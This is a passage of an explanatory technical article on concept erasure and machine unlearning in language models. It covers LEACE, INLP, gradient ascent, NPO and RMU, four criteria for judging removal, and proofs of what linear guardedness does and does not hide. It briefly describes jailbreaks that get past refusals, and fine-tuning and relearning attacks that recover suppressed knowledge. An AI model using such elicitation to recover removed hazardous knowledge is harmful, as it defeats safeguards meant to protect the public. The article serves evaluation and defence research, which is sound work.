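# How to judge whether something has been removed from an AI model: guardedness, retrain equivalence, benchmark accuracy and resistance to elicitation

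## What removal from a trained model means, and four ways to judge it

Removal means changing a trained model so that something it learned in training is gone while its other abilities stay. The target may be a private fact about a person, the text of a copyrighted novel, a signal of a job applicant's gender, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers mostly call this work concept erasure or machine unlearning.

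Deletion from a database is easy to check because each record has its own place, so an administrator can look and see that a deleted row is missing. A trained model instead spreads what it learned from a document over numbers that also encode thousands of other facts. To find out whether a fact is gone, people have to test the model and draw an inference from the result. Researchers use four tests, which measure quite different things.

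### Weights, activations and test questions

A language model is a calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word. The fixed numbers in the calculation, often billions of them, are the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind on a smaller collection of text, after the main training ends.

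For each input, the model also computes intermediate numbers, called activations, at each layer. The list of activations at a given layer is the model's representation of that input. Unlike the weights, activations change with the input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations alone, such as whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

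Most removal methods start from a forget set and a retain set. The forget set contains the examples, facts or questions whose influence or content should be removed, and the retain set represents what should stay. Evaluators often use multiple-choice questions to measure what remains in a model. They give the model a question with four options and count whichever letter it assigns the highest probability, A, B, C or D, as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on average.

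Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, generated random names with random years of birth and fine-tuned a model on them. One of the sentences is "Aidan Li was born in 1965", and the matching question offers 1961, 1958, 1965 and 1994. Since the year is random, no other text gives a clue to it, and a model that reliably picks 1965 must have got it from the fine-tuning. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, used the same principle to build a richer collection, with 200 fictitious authors and twenty questions and answers about each. Invented people are more practical than real ones here because the researchers know exactly which data taught the model the fact and need little compute to train another model without it.

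Suppose, then, that a developer has a model that has learned Aidan Li's birth year and now has to get rid of it.

### Three reasons to remove something

One reason to remove information from a model comes from fairness research. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, carry gender stereotypes along with meaning. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" to look for a "gender subspace" in the embeddings, then removed that component from gender-neutral words. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues wanted to keep hiring and loan decisions from depending on race, gender or age, and described this aim as "guarding" the protected attribute. A hiring classifier cannot base its decisions on gender if its inputs carry no usable trace of it.

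Privacy law gave rise to a separate line of research. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand erasure of their personal data, for example when they withdraw consent or when a company processed the data unlawfully (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). A company can delete the person's records, but a model it trained on them still exists. Cao and Yang proposed machine unlearning in 2015, and most early methods dealt with particular samples or facts. In principle, a company could discard the model and train a new one on everything except the person's data. This is far too expensive for large language models, and Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that outside auditors could not do it anyway because they have no access to the proprietary training data. The retrained model is still the ideal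 that cheaper methods try to approximate.

Safety researchers were the last to take up removal, and they wanted to remove whole fields of knowledge. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. A model without the dangerous knowledge couldn't reveal it even if a jailbreak worked. To measure such knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They left out truly sensitive material and asked about knowledge that leads to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it, so the benchmark measures hazardous knowledge by proxy. Researchers were still testing removal methods on it in November 2026. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses papers and documents on the hazardous topics as the forget set and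 Wikitext, a body of text from Wikipedia, as the retain set.

Forget sets differ between privacy and safety work. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, point out that in privacy work the forget and retain sets divide the real training data between them, while in safety work they contain examples of an unwanted and a wanted ability, which the model need not have seen before. Because of this difference, Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified part of the training data.

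### How developers try to remove things

Erasing a direction changes a model's activations but not its weights. Activations are points in a space with many dimensions, and if the points for men's names and women's names are separated along some direction, an editor can flatten the space along it. Ravfogel and colleagues do this in a loop. They train a linear classifier (one that predicts from a weighted sum of the coordinates) to predict the attribute, delete the component it uses from every representation, and train a new classifier on what remains, repeating until no such classifier does better than guessing. *LEACE* (2023) replaces the loop with a single formula that subtracts the part of the representation correlated with the attribute. Of all linear edits that remove this correlation, it makes the smallest mean squared change.

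Gradient ascent is ordinary training run backwards. Training moves the weights so that the loss falls; gradient ascent moves them so that the loss on the forget set rises, and 1965 becomes an ever less likely continuation of the sentence about Aidan Li. The hope is that this roughly undoes the original learning. But the loss has no ceiling, so the push never lets up, and a model that undergoes too much of it ends in gibberish, a failure that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call catastrophic collapse. Gradient difference adds a counterweight by training normally on the retain set at the same time. The developer minimises

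$$-L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $L$ is the usual loss on each set and $\alpha$ fixes how much the retain set counts. With $\alpha = 0$ this is plain gradient ascent again.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, changes the shape of the push. Zhang and colleagues took it from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and kept only the worse answers, here the contents of the forget set. Let $r$ be the probability that the edited model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

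$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. Differentiating shows what this does: each example pushes on the weights as it would in gradient ascent, but multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. That factor is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable. So an example that the model has already stopped producing soon has almost no effect. As $\beta$ goes to 0 the method turns back into gradient ascent. In practice developers often add a retain-set loss to NPO as well.

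RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is the method that Li and colleagues released with their benchmark. It is a form of fine-tuning, so it does change the weights, but its target is the activations at a chosen layer. *TULIP* (2026) describes the forget half of the method as moving the activations on forget-set text towards a random direction of fixed length. In symbols, the loss is

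$$\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\rVert^2,$$

averaged over forget-set texts $x_f$ and retain-set texts $x_r$. Here $h$ stands for the edited model's activations, $h_0$ for the original model's, $u$ for the random direction and $c$ for its length. On dangerous text the later layers then receive something close to noise, and on harmless text they receive roughly what they always did.

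Developers can filter the training data before they train a model, by finding the unwanted material in the corpus, taking it out, and training on the rest. Strictly, this is prevention rather than removal, and applying it to an existing model amounts to retraining. The developer has to sort the entire corpus, which is daunting at web scale, and then pay for a full training run. If the filter misses nothing, the result is the retrained model itself, which many papers call the oracle.

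Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make models that are smaller and cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues use it for removal. They first apply one of the methods above to the teacher, so that the unwanted ability no longer shows in its outputs, and then train a student from random weights on those outputs. Because the student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights, any trace of the ability left in them should not carry over. Training a student from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they also propose a less demanding variant in which the student starts as a copy of the teacher with its weights shrunk and some noise added. Adding more noise brings the student closer to a random start, but more training is then needed to repair it.

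### Four criteria, applied to one birth year

After any of these procedures the developer has an edited model and a question about whether it worked. The four criteria are these:

- Guardedness: no probe of a stated kind can predict the attribute from the model's activations better than a constant guess can.
- Retrain equivalence: the edited model is indistinguishable, in its weights or in its outputs, from a model retrained without the forget set.
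- Near-random accuracy: on questions about the forget set, the edited model scores about what blind guessing would score.
- Resistance to elicitation: someone who tries to bring the knowledge back gets no further with the edited model than with a control model that never had it.

Testing for guardedness requires more names than Aidan Li's, because a probe needs many examples to learn from. An evaluator would collect the model's activations for several hundred names, label each name by whether the person was born before 1960, and train a probe to predict the labels from the activations. If 60% of the people were born in 1960 or later, always guessing "1960 or later" is right 60% of the time, so birth period counts as guarded only if the probe can't beat 60%. The evaluator looks only at the activations, not at how the model would answer a question about Aidan Li.

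To test retrain equivalence, the developer removes every sentence about Aidan Li from the fine-tuning data, trains again from the same starting point and compares the retrained model with the edited one. The retrained model has not learned the year, but it will still favour some answer. If the name, or the other birthdays in the data, makes it favour 1961, the edited model should favour 1961 about as strongly. If it happens to favour 1965 by luck, the edited model should too. An edited model that refuses every question about Aidan Li can therefore fail this test while revealing nothing, because the retrained model would have given an answer.

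Near-random accuracy is by far the easiest criterion to check, because it requires only a list of questions, not a second model or access to the weights. A blind guesser has a one-in-four chance of getting any single question right, so the evaluator needs to ask about many of the deleted people. Deeb and Roger split their birthdays into subsets of 157, for which blind guessing yields about 39 correct answers. Chance can easily move that by ten either way, so any score from the high twenties to about fifty is hard to tell from luck. Unlike retrain equivalence, this criterion fixes the target in advance at 25%, whatever a model trained without the data would have scored.

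Resistance to elicitation tests the edit against an attacker. Elicitation is any attempt to make a model show knowledge that it does not show by default, from a cleverly worded prompt to further training. In Deeb and Roger's version, the attacker already has some of the deleted birthdays, such as Alla Nelles's (1936), and fine-tunes the edited model on those. The attacker then asks about Aidan Li, whose birth year can't be inferred from Alla Nelles's. If the model goes back to picking 1965, and does the same for the other people whose birthdays the attacker didn't have, the years were still in the weights. The edit had only stopped the model from showing them, which researchers call suppression. As a control, the same fine-tuning on a model that never learned any of the birthdays shows how much the attacker gains from practice with the question format alone. Lee and colleagues run a harsher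 test, a relearning attack, in which the attacker fine-tunes on forget-set data and measures how quickly the ability returns. Comparison with a retrained model is essential here, because enough training on the deleted material would teach it to any model. The result counts as a sign that something was left only if the edited model regains the ability faster than the retrained model learns it.

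## The case for guardedness: no classifier of a given kind can read the attribute

When a probe fails to find an attribute in a model's activations, that proves little, because a different probe might succeed. Researchers ran into this problem with adversarial training, in which one network learns its main task while a second is trained to predict the protected attribute from the first one's representations, and the first is penalised whenever the second succeeds. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg trained new classifiers on representations from which the second network could no longer predict the attribute. The new classifiers often could, even though they had the same architecture as the second network.

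Guardedness avoids the problem by covering a whole family of classifiers. Anyone who claims it has to name the family, and so describe the adversary. Linear classifiers also have an exact condition to check, and a formula that makes any set of representations satisfy it.

### Removing one classifier after another

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues defined representations as guarded against a given family of classifiers if no classifier in that family can predict the attribute better than always guessing the most common label. Representations guarded against all linear classifiers are called linearly guarded.

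Their method for getting there is the loop from the previous section, iterative nullspace projection or INLP. For an attribute with two values, a linear classifier has a weight vector $w$ and reads a representation $x$ only through the product $w \cdot x$. The vectors for which this product is zero make up the nullspace of $w$. Projecting $x$ onto the nullspace means subtracting its component along $w$:

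$$x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

The classifier now gives the same output for every input. Other directions may still correlate with the attribute, so the loop repeats, and each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings. From the 150,000 most common words, they took the 7,500 with the strongest male bias, the 7,500 with the strongest female bias and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier could tell the male-biased words from the female-biased ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of the loop, accuracy was 49.3%. Learning the directions from data worked much better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-chosen directions, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at 80.7%.

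The loop can remove many dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers to remove gender from biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model from Google, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They took the large number of rounds as evidence that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender.

That inference doesn't hold, as Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. Suppose $S$ and $N$ are independent, normally distributed quantities, and the label is the sign of $S$. If the representation is $(S, N)$, the first classifier finds $S$, and one projection removes all information about the label. If the same information is written as $(S+N, N)$, the best linear classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first to get $S$. But the orthogonal projection keeps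 the sum of the two coordinates, $S + 2N$, which still carries information about $S$. The loop therefore needs a second round, which removes the only remaining dimension and destroys $N$ as well, although $N$ has nothing to do with the label. The label depends on one quantity in both versions, but the change of coordinates doubles the number of rounds.

### How much a limited reader can learn

To improve on the loop, researchers needed a measure of how much a linear classifier could learn from a representation. Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, assumes unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would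 decrypt them, but they are useless to someone who can't break the code.

Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors. Each predictor $f$ takes in $X$, here the representation, and gives a probability for each value of $Z$, here the attribute. The best loss the family can reach is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Z)\right],$$

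where $f[X](Z)$ is the probability that $f$ gives to the true value. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the best loss for predictors that see no input at all. The V-information from $X$ to $Z$, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z)$, is the amount by which seeing the input lowers the best loss: $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ minus $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X)$.

Suppose half the people in a dataset are women. Without any input, the best prediction is 50%, which gives a loss of 1 bit per person. If the best linear probe assigns 80% probability to the right answer for every person, its loss is $-\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.32$ bits, so the representation holds 0.68 bits of V-information about gender for linear probes. The family must let a predictor ignore its input, so V-information is never negative. If the family contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon mutual information.

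Xu and colleagues also proved that an auditor can estimate V-information from a finite sample with a known margin of error. This margin typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Shannon information, by contrast, is hard to estimate when representations have hundreds of dimensions.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, turned this into a definition with a tolerance, under which an edit $h$ ε-guards the representation if $I_{\mathcal{V}}(h(X) \to Z) < \varepsilon$. They point out that low V-information doesn't guarantee low accuracy. A classifier that gives the right answer a probability of 50.1% every time is always right, but its loss is almost the same as a coin flip's. So they define a second version, in which no classifier in the family may beat the accuracy of the best constant guess by ε or more.

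The accuracy version limits how much a linear decision rule can favor one group over another. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and no linear classifier can guess gender correctly more than 51% of the time. An employer then trains a linear hiring rule on the representations. The rule can also serve as a gender classifier if we guess "man" when it accepts someone and "woman" when it rejects them. If its acceptance rate were 10 percentage points higher for men, those guesses would be right 55% of the time, which contradicts the guarantee. The acceptance rates can therefore differ by at most two percentage points, whatever the rule was trained to predict. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell prove this for any linear rule with two outcomes, though rules with more outcomes can recover the attribute.

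### Five equivalent conditions

Belrose and colleagues showed in *LEACE* that linear guardedness can be checked by comparing averages, so there is no need to train every possible linear classifier, which would be impossible.

They consider predictors of the form $\eta(x) = b + Ax$, which give a score to each class, and losses $L$ that are convex in the scores. Convex means that the average of the loss at two points is never below the loss at their midpoint. Cross-entropy (the loss $-\log f[X](Z)$ above) and squared error are both convex. By their definition, $X$ linearly guards $Z$ if, for all such losses, no other random vector would be worse for predicting $Z$. These five conditions are equivalent:

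1. $X$ linearly guards $Z$.
2. For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant.
3. Every class has the same mean representation: $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] = \mathbb{E}[X]$ for all $i$.
4. Every coordinate of $X$ has zero covariance with every class label.
5. Every linear predictor has the same average output in every class.

Conditions 1 and 2 are equivalent because the possible random vectors include one that is always zero. A predictor given only zeros can do no better than a constant prediction, so no predictor can do better than that on a worst possible $X$ either.

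The central result is that condition 3 implies condition 2. The proof relies on Jensen's inequality, which extends the midpoint property to any average: for a convex function, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. Take any linear predictor $b + Ax$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\left[L(b+AX,\,Z)\right] &= \mathbb{E}_Z\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(b+AX,\,Z) \mid Z\right] \\
&\ge \mathbb{E}_Z\, L\left(b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z],\; Z\right) \\
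&= \mathbb{E}_Z\, L\left(b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X],\; Z\right).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the average loss within each class, averaged over the classes. The second line follows from Jensen's inequality, because replacing all the members of a class by their mean can't raise that class's average loss. The average passes inside $b + Ax$ because the predictor is linear. The third line uses the assumption that all the class means equal $\mathbb{E}[X]$. The scores on that line, $b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X]$, don't depend on the input, so they are a constant prediction. Every linear predictor therefore has at least as high a loss as some constant, so none can beat the best constant.

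For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant under cross-entropy. Let $p_i$ be the probability that this constant gives to class $i$. Since it is optimal, small changes to $b$ and $A$ can't reduce the loss, so all the derivatives are zero. The derivative for $b_i$ is $p_i - P(Z=i)$, so $p_i$ must equal the share of class $i$ in the data. The derivative for row $i$ of $A$ is

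$$p_i\,\mathbb{E}[X] - P(Z=i)\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i].$$

Setting this to zero and dividing by $p_i$ gives $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] = \mathbb{E}[X]$. If the class means differed, tilting $A$ slightly towards the difference would lower the loss.

The other two conditions follow. The covariance between a coordinate of $X$ and the label for class $j$ is $P(Z=j)$ times the gap between that coordinate's mean in class $j$ and its overall mean, so the covariance is zero exactly when that gap is zero. A linear predictor's average output in a class is its output at the class mean, so classes with equal means have equal average outputs.

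Linear guardedness is a guarantee about expected convex loss, and accuracy isn't convex. Suppose that members of class A sit at −1 nine times out of ten and at 9 otherwise, while those of class B sit at 1 nine times out of ten and at −9 otherwise. Both classes have mean zero, so they are linearly guarded, yet guessing B for every positive number and A for every negative one is right 90% of the time. A probe trained with cross-entropy would not find this rule, because the effects of the far and near points cancel out exactly and the probe learns to ignore its input. An auditor who trains probes in the normal way will therefore see nothing, even though a linear cut-off can still predict the class. The argument about hiring rules depends on the accuracy version of guardedness, which equal means don't provide.

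### The LEACE formula

Condition 4 shows how to build an eraser. Let $\Sigma_{XZ}$ be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of $X$ and the class labels. If an edit replaces $x$ by $Px + b$, the new covariances are $P\Sigma_{XZ}$. The edited representation is linearly guarded exactly when $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$.

Many matrices do this, including the one that sends everything to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the edit that does it with the smallest mean squared change:

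$$r(x) = x - W^{+} Q\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

$W$ is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of $X$. It makes the coordinates of the data uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. $Q$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, which contains the directions that correlate with the label after whitening. $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. So the formula whitens the data, picks out the part that correlates with the label, converts it back to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

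Take two equally likely classes with means $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, where the covariance matrix of all the points together is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The covariance with the label points along $(1,0)$, the direction from one class mean to the other. The obvious edit deletes the first coordinate, sending $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(0, x_2)$. This is the orthogonal projection, and its mean squared change is 2, the variance of $x_1$.

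LEACE whitens the data before projecting. The data have variance 3 along the diagonal $(1,1)$ and variance 1 along $(1,-1)$, so whitening shrinks the first diagonal by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$ and moves the class means to about $(0.79, -0.21)$ and $(-0.79, 0.21)$. Projecting away the direction between them leaves the line through $(0.21, 0.79)$. Undoing the whitening moves this line to the one through $(0.58, 1.15)$, on which the first coordinate is half the second. LEACE therefore sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2/2, x_2)$. Both class means go to $(0,0)$, as they do under the orthogonal projection, but the mean squared change is smaller, at 1.5.

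The reason is that guardedness determines which direction must disappear, not what should take its place. Here $x_2$ has mean zero in both classes, so the editor can safely put any multiple $a x_2$ in the first coordinate. The mean squared change is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x_1 - a x_2)^2\right] = 2 - 2a + 2a^2.$$

The orthogonal projection sets $a = 0$. The minimum is at $a = 1/2$, where $x_2/2$ is the best linear estimate of $x_1$ from $x_2$. LEACE is called an oblique projection because it moves points in a direction that isn't perpendicular to the line they land on. If the two coordinates were uncorrelated, the best estimate would be zero and the two edits would be the same. Developers can also steer a model by subtracting a concept's direction from its activations as it runs. According to a corollary in *MidSteer* (2026), this is the same edit as LEACE when the data are already centred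 and whitened.

On the example that defeated the loop, $(S+N, N)$, LEACE gives $(N, N)$. It removes $S$ in one step and keeps $N$.

The value of the smaller change depends on whether the later layers are retrained. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proved that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained on either output makes the same predictions, provided the training uses no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). In the example, this is because $(0, x_2)$ and $(x_2/2, x_2)$ both contain only the information in $x_2$. The oblique map works better when the later layers stay frozen, as they normally do in a language model. Those layers were trained on inputs whose first coordinate varied, and LEACE fills that coordinate with its best estimate instead of a zero.

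### Gender in BERT embeddings

Belrose and colleagues tested the formula on short biographies labelled by gender and profession. They ran each biography through BERT without changing its weights, took the last-layer vector that summarises the text, and applied LEACE to remove gender. LEACE removed a single dimension, and logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, could then predict gender only at chance level. INLP didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance with small edits. RLACE, which searches for the projection by training an eraser and a classifier against each other, came close but took about a hundred times as long as LEACE.

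They also measured how the edit affected a classifier that predicts profession. For each profession, they compared the share of women that the classifier identified correctly with the share of men. They then took the root mean square of these gaps, which fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after the edit. The correlation between the gap in a profession and its percentage of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

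When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% but the gap went back up to 0.158. About two thirds of the fairness gain had disappeared, although gender was still linearly guarded. This is consistent with the theorem, because condition 5 makes the average output for all men equal to the average output for all women, while the gap compares men and women within each profession.

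### Part of speech at every layer

Editing one layer of a language model doesn't prevent other layers from encoding the attribute. Belrose and colleagues address this with a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, apply it, pass the edited activations to the second layer, fit LEACE there, and continue through the last layer. The order matters because each edit changes the inputs to later layers. If they fitted all the erasers on the original model and applied them together, the later erasers would use averages that no longer matched the activations.

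INLP would be too destructive for this. In a separate experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from a single layer, yet a classifier could still predict part of speech (noun, verb and so on) better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed the part-of-speech information by erasing 17 dimensions.

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven models, three from Meta's LLaMA family and four from EleutherAI's Pythia family. They fitted the erasers on about four million tokens (words or pieces of words) with automatically generated labels, and measured the loss on another four million. As a control, they removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. They also compared LEACE with an earlier method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), which deletes the same directions by orthogonal projection. The table gives the loss in bits per byte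 of text, where lower is better. The last row shows the loss for a predictor that uses only how often each token occurs.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
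| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Removing part of speech seriously harmed the models, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. With frozen layers, the gap between LEACE and SAL is what we would expect from the worked example, but SAL also lacks LEACE's correction for the mean, so the angle of projection may not explain the whole gap.

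Some of the LEACE results look too bad to be explained by the loss of part of speech alone. After scrubbing, three of the Pythia models did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part of speech should still be able to use word frequencies. The edits probably also damaged other things, or produced activations that the later layers couldn't handle.

An oblique projection can make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In the worked example, LEACE sends $(0, 2)$ to $(1, 2)$. This growth can compound over many layers, and in early runs the activations of some models grew until the calculation broke down. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing in just enough of the orthogonal projection to stop the total variance from growing. The mixture is still linearly guarded, because any weighted average of two matrices that send $\Sigma_{XZ}$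 to zero also sends it to zero.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to linear classifiers, and nonlinear ones can often still recover the attribute. It also covers only one attribute, as defined by the labels used to fit the eraser. An eraser fitted to noun and verb labels removes information about tense only where tense correlates with those labels.

Equal means across a whole population don't imply equal means within its subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender might be guarded across all biographies and still be readable among those of nurses. They tried to prevent this by training each classifier in the loop on a single, randomly chosen profession. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, where they tried to hide whether the patient had a chest tube. Most patients with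 tubes also had a collapsed lung. After LEACE, the presence of a tube was linearly guarded across the whole dataset, but a linear classifier that was also given the diagnosis could still rank patients with tubes above those without slightly better than chance.

He and colleagues proved that some leak of this kind is unavoidable if the representation remains linearly useful for the diagnosis. Suppose that patients with and without tubes had the same mean within each diagnosis. Most patients with tubes have a collapsed lung, so their overall mean would be closer to the collapsed-lung mean than the other patients' overall mean would be. Because the two overall means would differ, the tube would not be guarded in the whole dataset. An editor therefore has to choose the population in which the attribute should be guarded.

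The theorem applies to exact averages, but in practice the editor estimates them from a sample. The class means are exactly equal on that sample after erasure, so a linear probe trained and tested on it must fail, which provides no evidence about new data. He and colleagues checked this with 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, using four image models. They scored probes by the probability that a randomly chosen person with the attribute ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The linear probes scored exactly 0.5 every time on the data used to fit the eraser, but averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on photographs of new people, depending on the model. The remaining difference between the means decreases with sample size and increases with the number of dimensions, so an auditor should test on fresh data and report how much data the editor used.

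The guarantee holds only at the point in the network where the edit is made. Unlike Shannon information, V-information can increase when a model processes its input, just as decrypting a message makes it readable. An attribute that no linear classifier can read at one layer can therefore become readable at the next, so scrubbing has to repeat the edit throughout the model. Because the weights don't change, anyone who has the model can run it without the edit and read the original activations.

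## What linearly guarded representations still reveal

Suppose class A has clusters of points at (1,1) and (−1,−1), class B has clusters at (1,−1) and (−1,1), and all four clusters are the same size. Both classes have their mean at (0,0), so the data are linearly guarded. LEACE subtracts only what correlates with the label, so it would return every point unchanged. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for every point in A and −1 for every point in B, so a classifier that can multiply the coordinates can label every point correctly.

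This can matter even if only linear classifiers use the edited representations. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, by Ravfogel and colleagues, uses four clusters like these to show that a final linear layer, such as the one that scores possible next words in a language model, can bring back what a linear classifier can't find. Some of the early work on linear erasure, including the paper that introduced INLP, relied on the assumption that it couldn't.

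### Naming the quadrant

A softmax classifier computes a linear score for each class, raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities. Take four classes, one per quadrant, with weight vectors $\alpha(1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,-1)$ and $\alpha(1,-1)$. At the point (1,1) the scores are $2\alpha$, 0, $-2\alpha$ and 0, so the correct quadrant gets the probability

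$$\frac{e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha} + 2 + e^{-2\alpha}}.$$

This is 78% for $\alpha = 1$ and over 99% for $\alpha = 3$. A second linear classifier, trained on only the name of the quadrant, can recover the class perfectly by putting positive weight on the upper right and lower left and negative weight on the other two.

The four scores are linear functions of the point, so each has the same average in A as in B. The leak comes from picking the largest score, which isn't a linear operation. A language model makes the same kind of choice among tens of thousands of tokens.

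### Two labels or more

For downstream classifiers with only two labels, Ravfogel and colleagues proved a bound on the leak. They limit the attacker to discretised classifiers. Such a classifier draws one flat boundary through the space and gives an attribute value the probability $\delta$ on one side and $1-\delta$ on the other, with $\delta$ fixed in advance. Call this family $\mathcal{V}^\delta$. Let $h(X)$ be the edited representation, $Z$ an attribute with two values, and $\hat{Y}$ the yes-or-no output of any linear rule applied to $h(X)$. Then

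$$I_{\mathcal{V}^\delta}(h(X) \to Z) < \varepsilon \quad\text{implies}\quad I_{\mathcal{V}^\delta}(\hat{Y} \to Z) < \varepsilon.$$

An attacker who sees only $\hat{Y}$ can at most assign one probability to each side of the rule's boundary. A discretised classifier applied to $h(X)$ could use the same boundary and assign the same probabilities, provided no point lies exactly on the boundary. The output therefore can't be more useful to this attacker than the whole representation.

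The restriction to discretised classifiers matters a lot, because a linear cut-off can predict a class even when the class means are equal. In the four clusters, an employer who accepts everyone with $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ takes half of class A and nobody from class B. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the clusters aren't guarded against discretised classifiers. One that guesses A above the same cut-off and B below it is right three times out of four. LEACE only makes the class means equal, so it doesn't guarantee the bound even for yes-or-no decisions.

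With more labels there is no such bound. Suppose that hyperplanes through the origin divide the space into regions, each containing members of only one class. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, even if the data are guarded against log-linear classifiers (the family that includes logistic regression and softmax), for any $\eta > 0$ some softmax classifier's predicted labels carry more than $1-\eta$ bits of V-information about the class. The maximum for an attribute with two equally common values is one bit.

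This couldn't happen with Shannon information, which obeys the data-processing inequality, which says that no calculation on $X$ can make it more informative about $Z$. If a predictor $g$ does well on processed data $f(X)$, then the combined predictor $g(f(X))$ does equally well on $X$. The family of all predictors includes this combination, but a restricted family may not. For example, naming the quadrant and then weighing the names takes two linear classifiers, and their combination isn't linear, so the linear family can use it only if the quadrant has already been named. In the theorem for two labels, the combination stays inside the family, so the inequality holds.

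Ravfogel and colleagues also tried to build such a classifier for real data. They used RLACE to hide gender in BERT's representations of biographies, until linear classifiers predicted gender at most two percentage points better than always guessing the majority gender. Then they trained two classifiers together, the first to give each biography one of several labels and the second to guess gender from the label alone. With four to eight labels, the pair recovered gender almost perfectly. The labels had no meaning of their own, since the first classifier was trained to assign them in whatever way exposed gender. In a separate test with two labels, classifiers trained to tell one profession from another revealed far less about gender than classifiers trained to reveal it.

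### An attacker who knows the diagnosis

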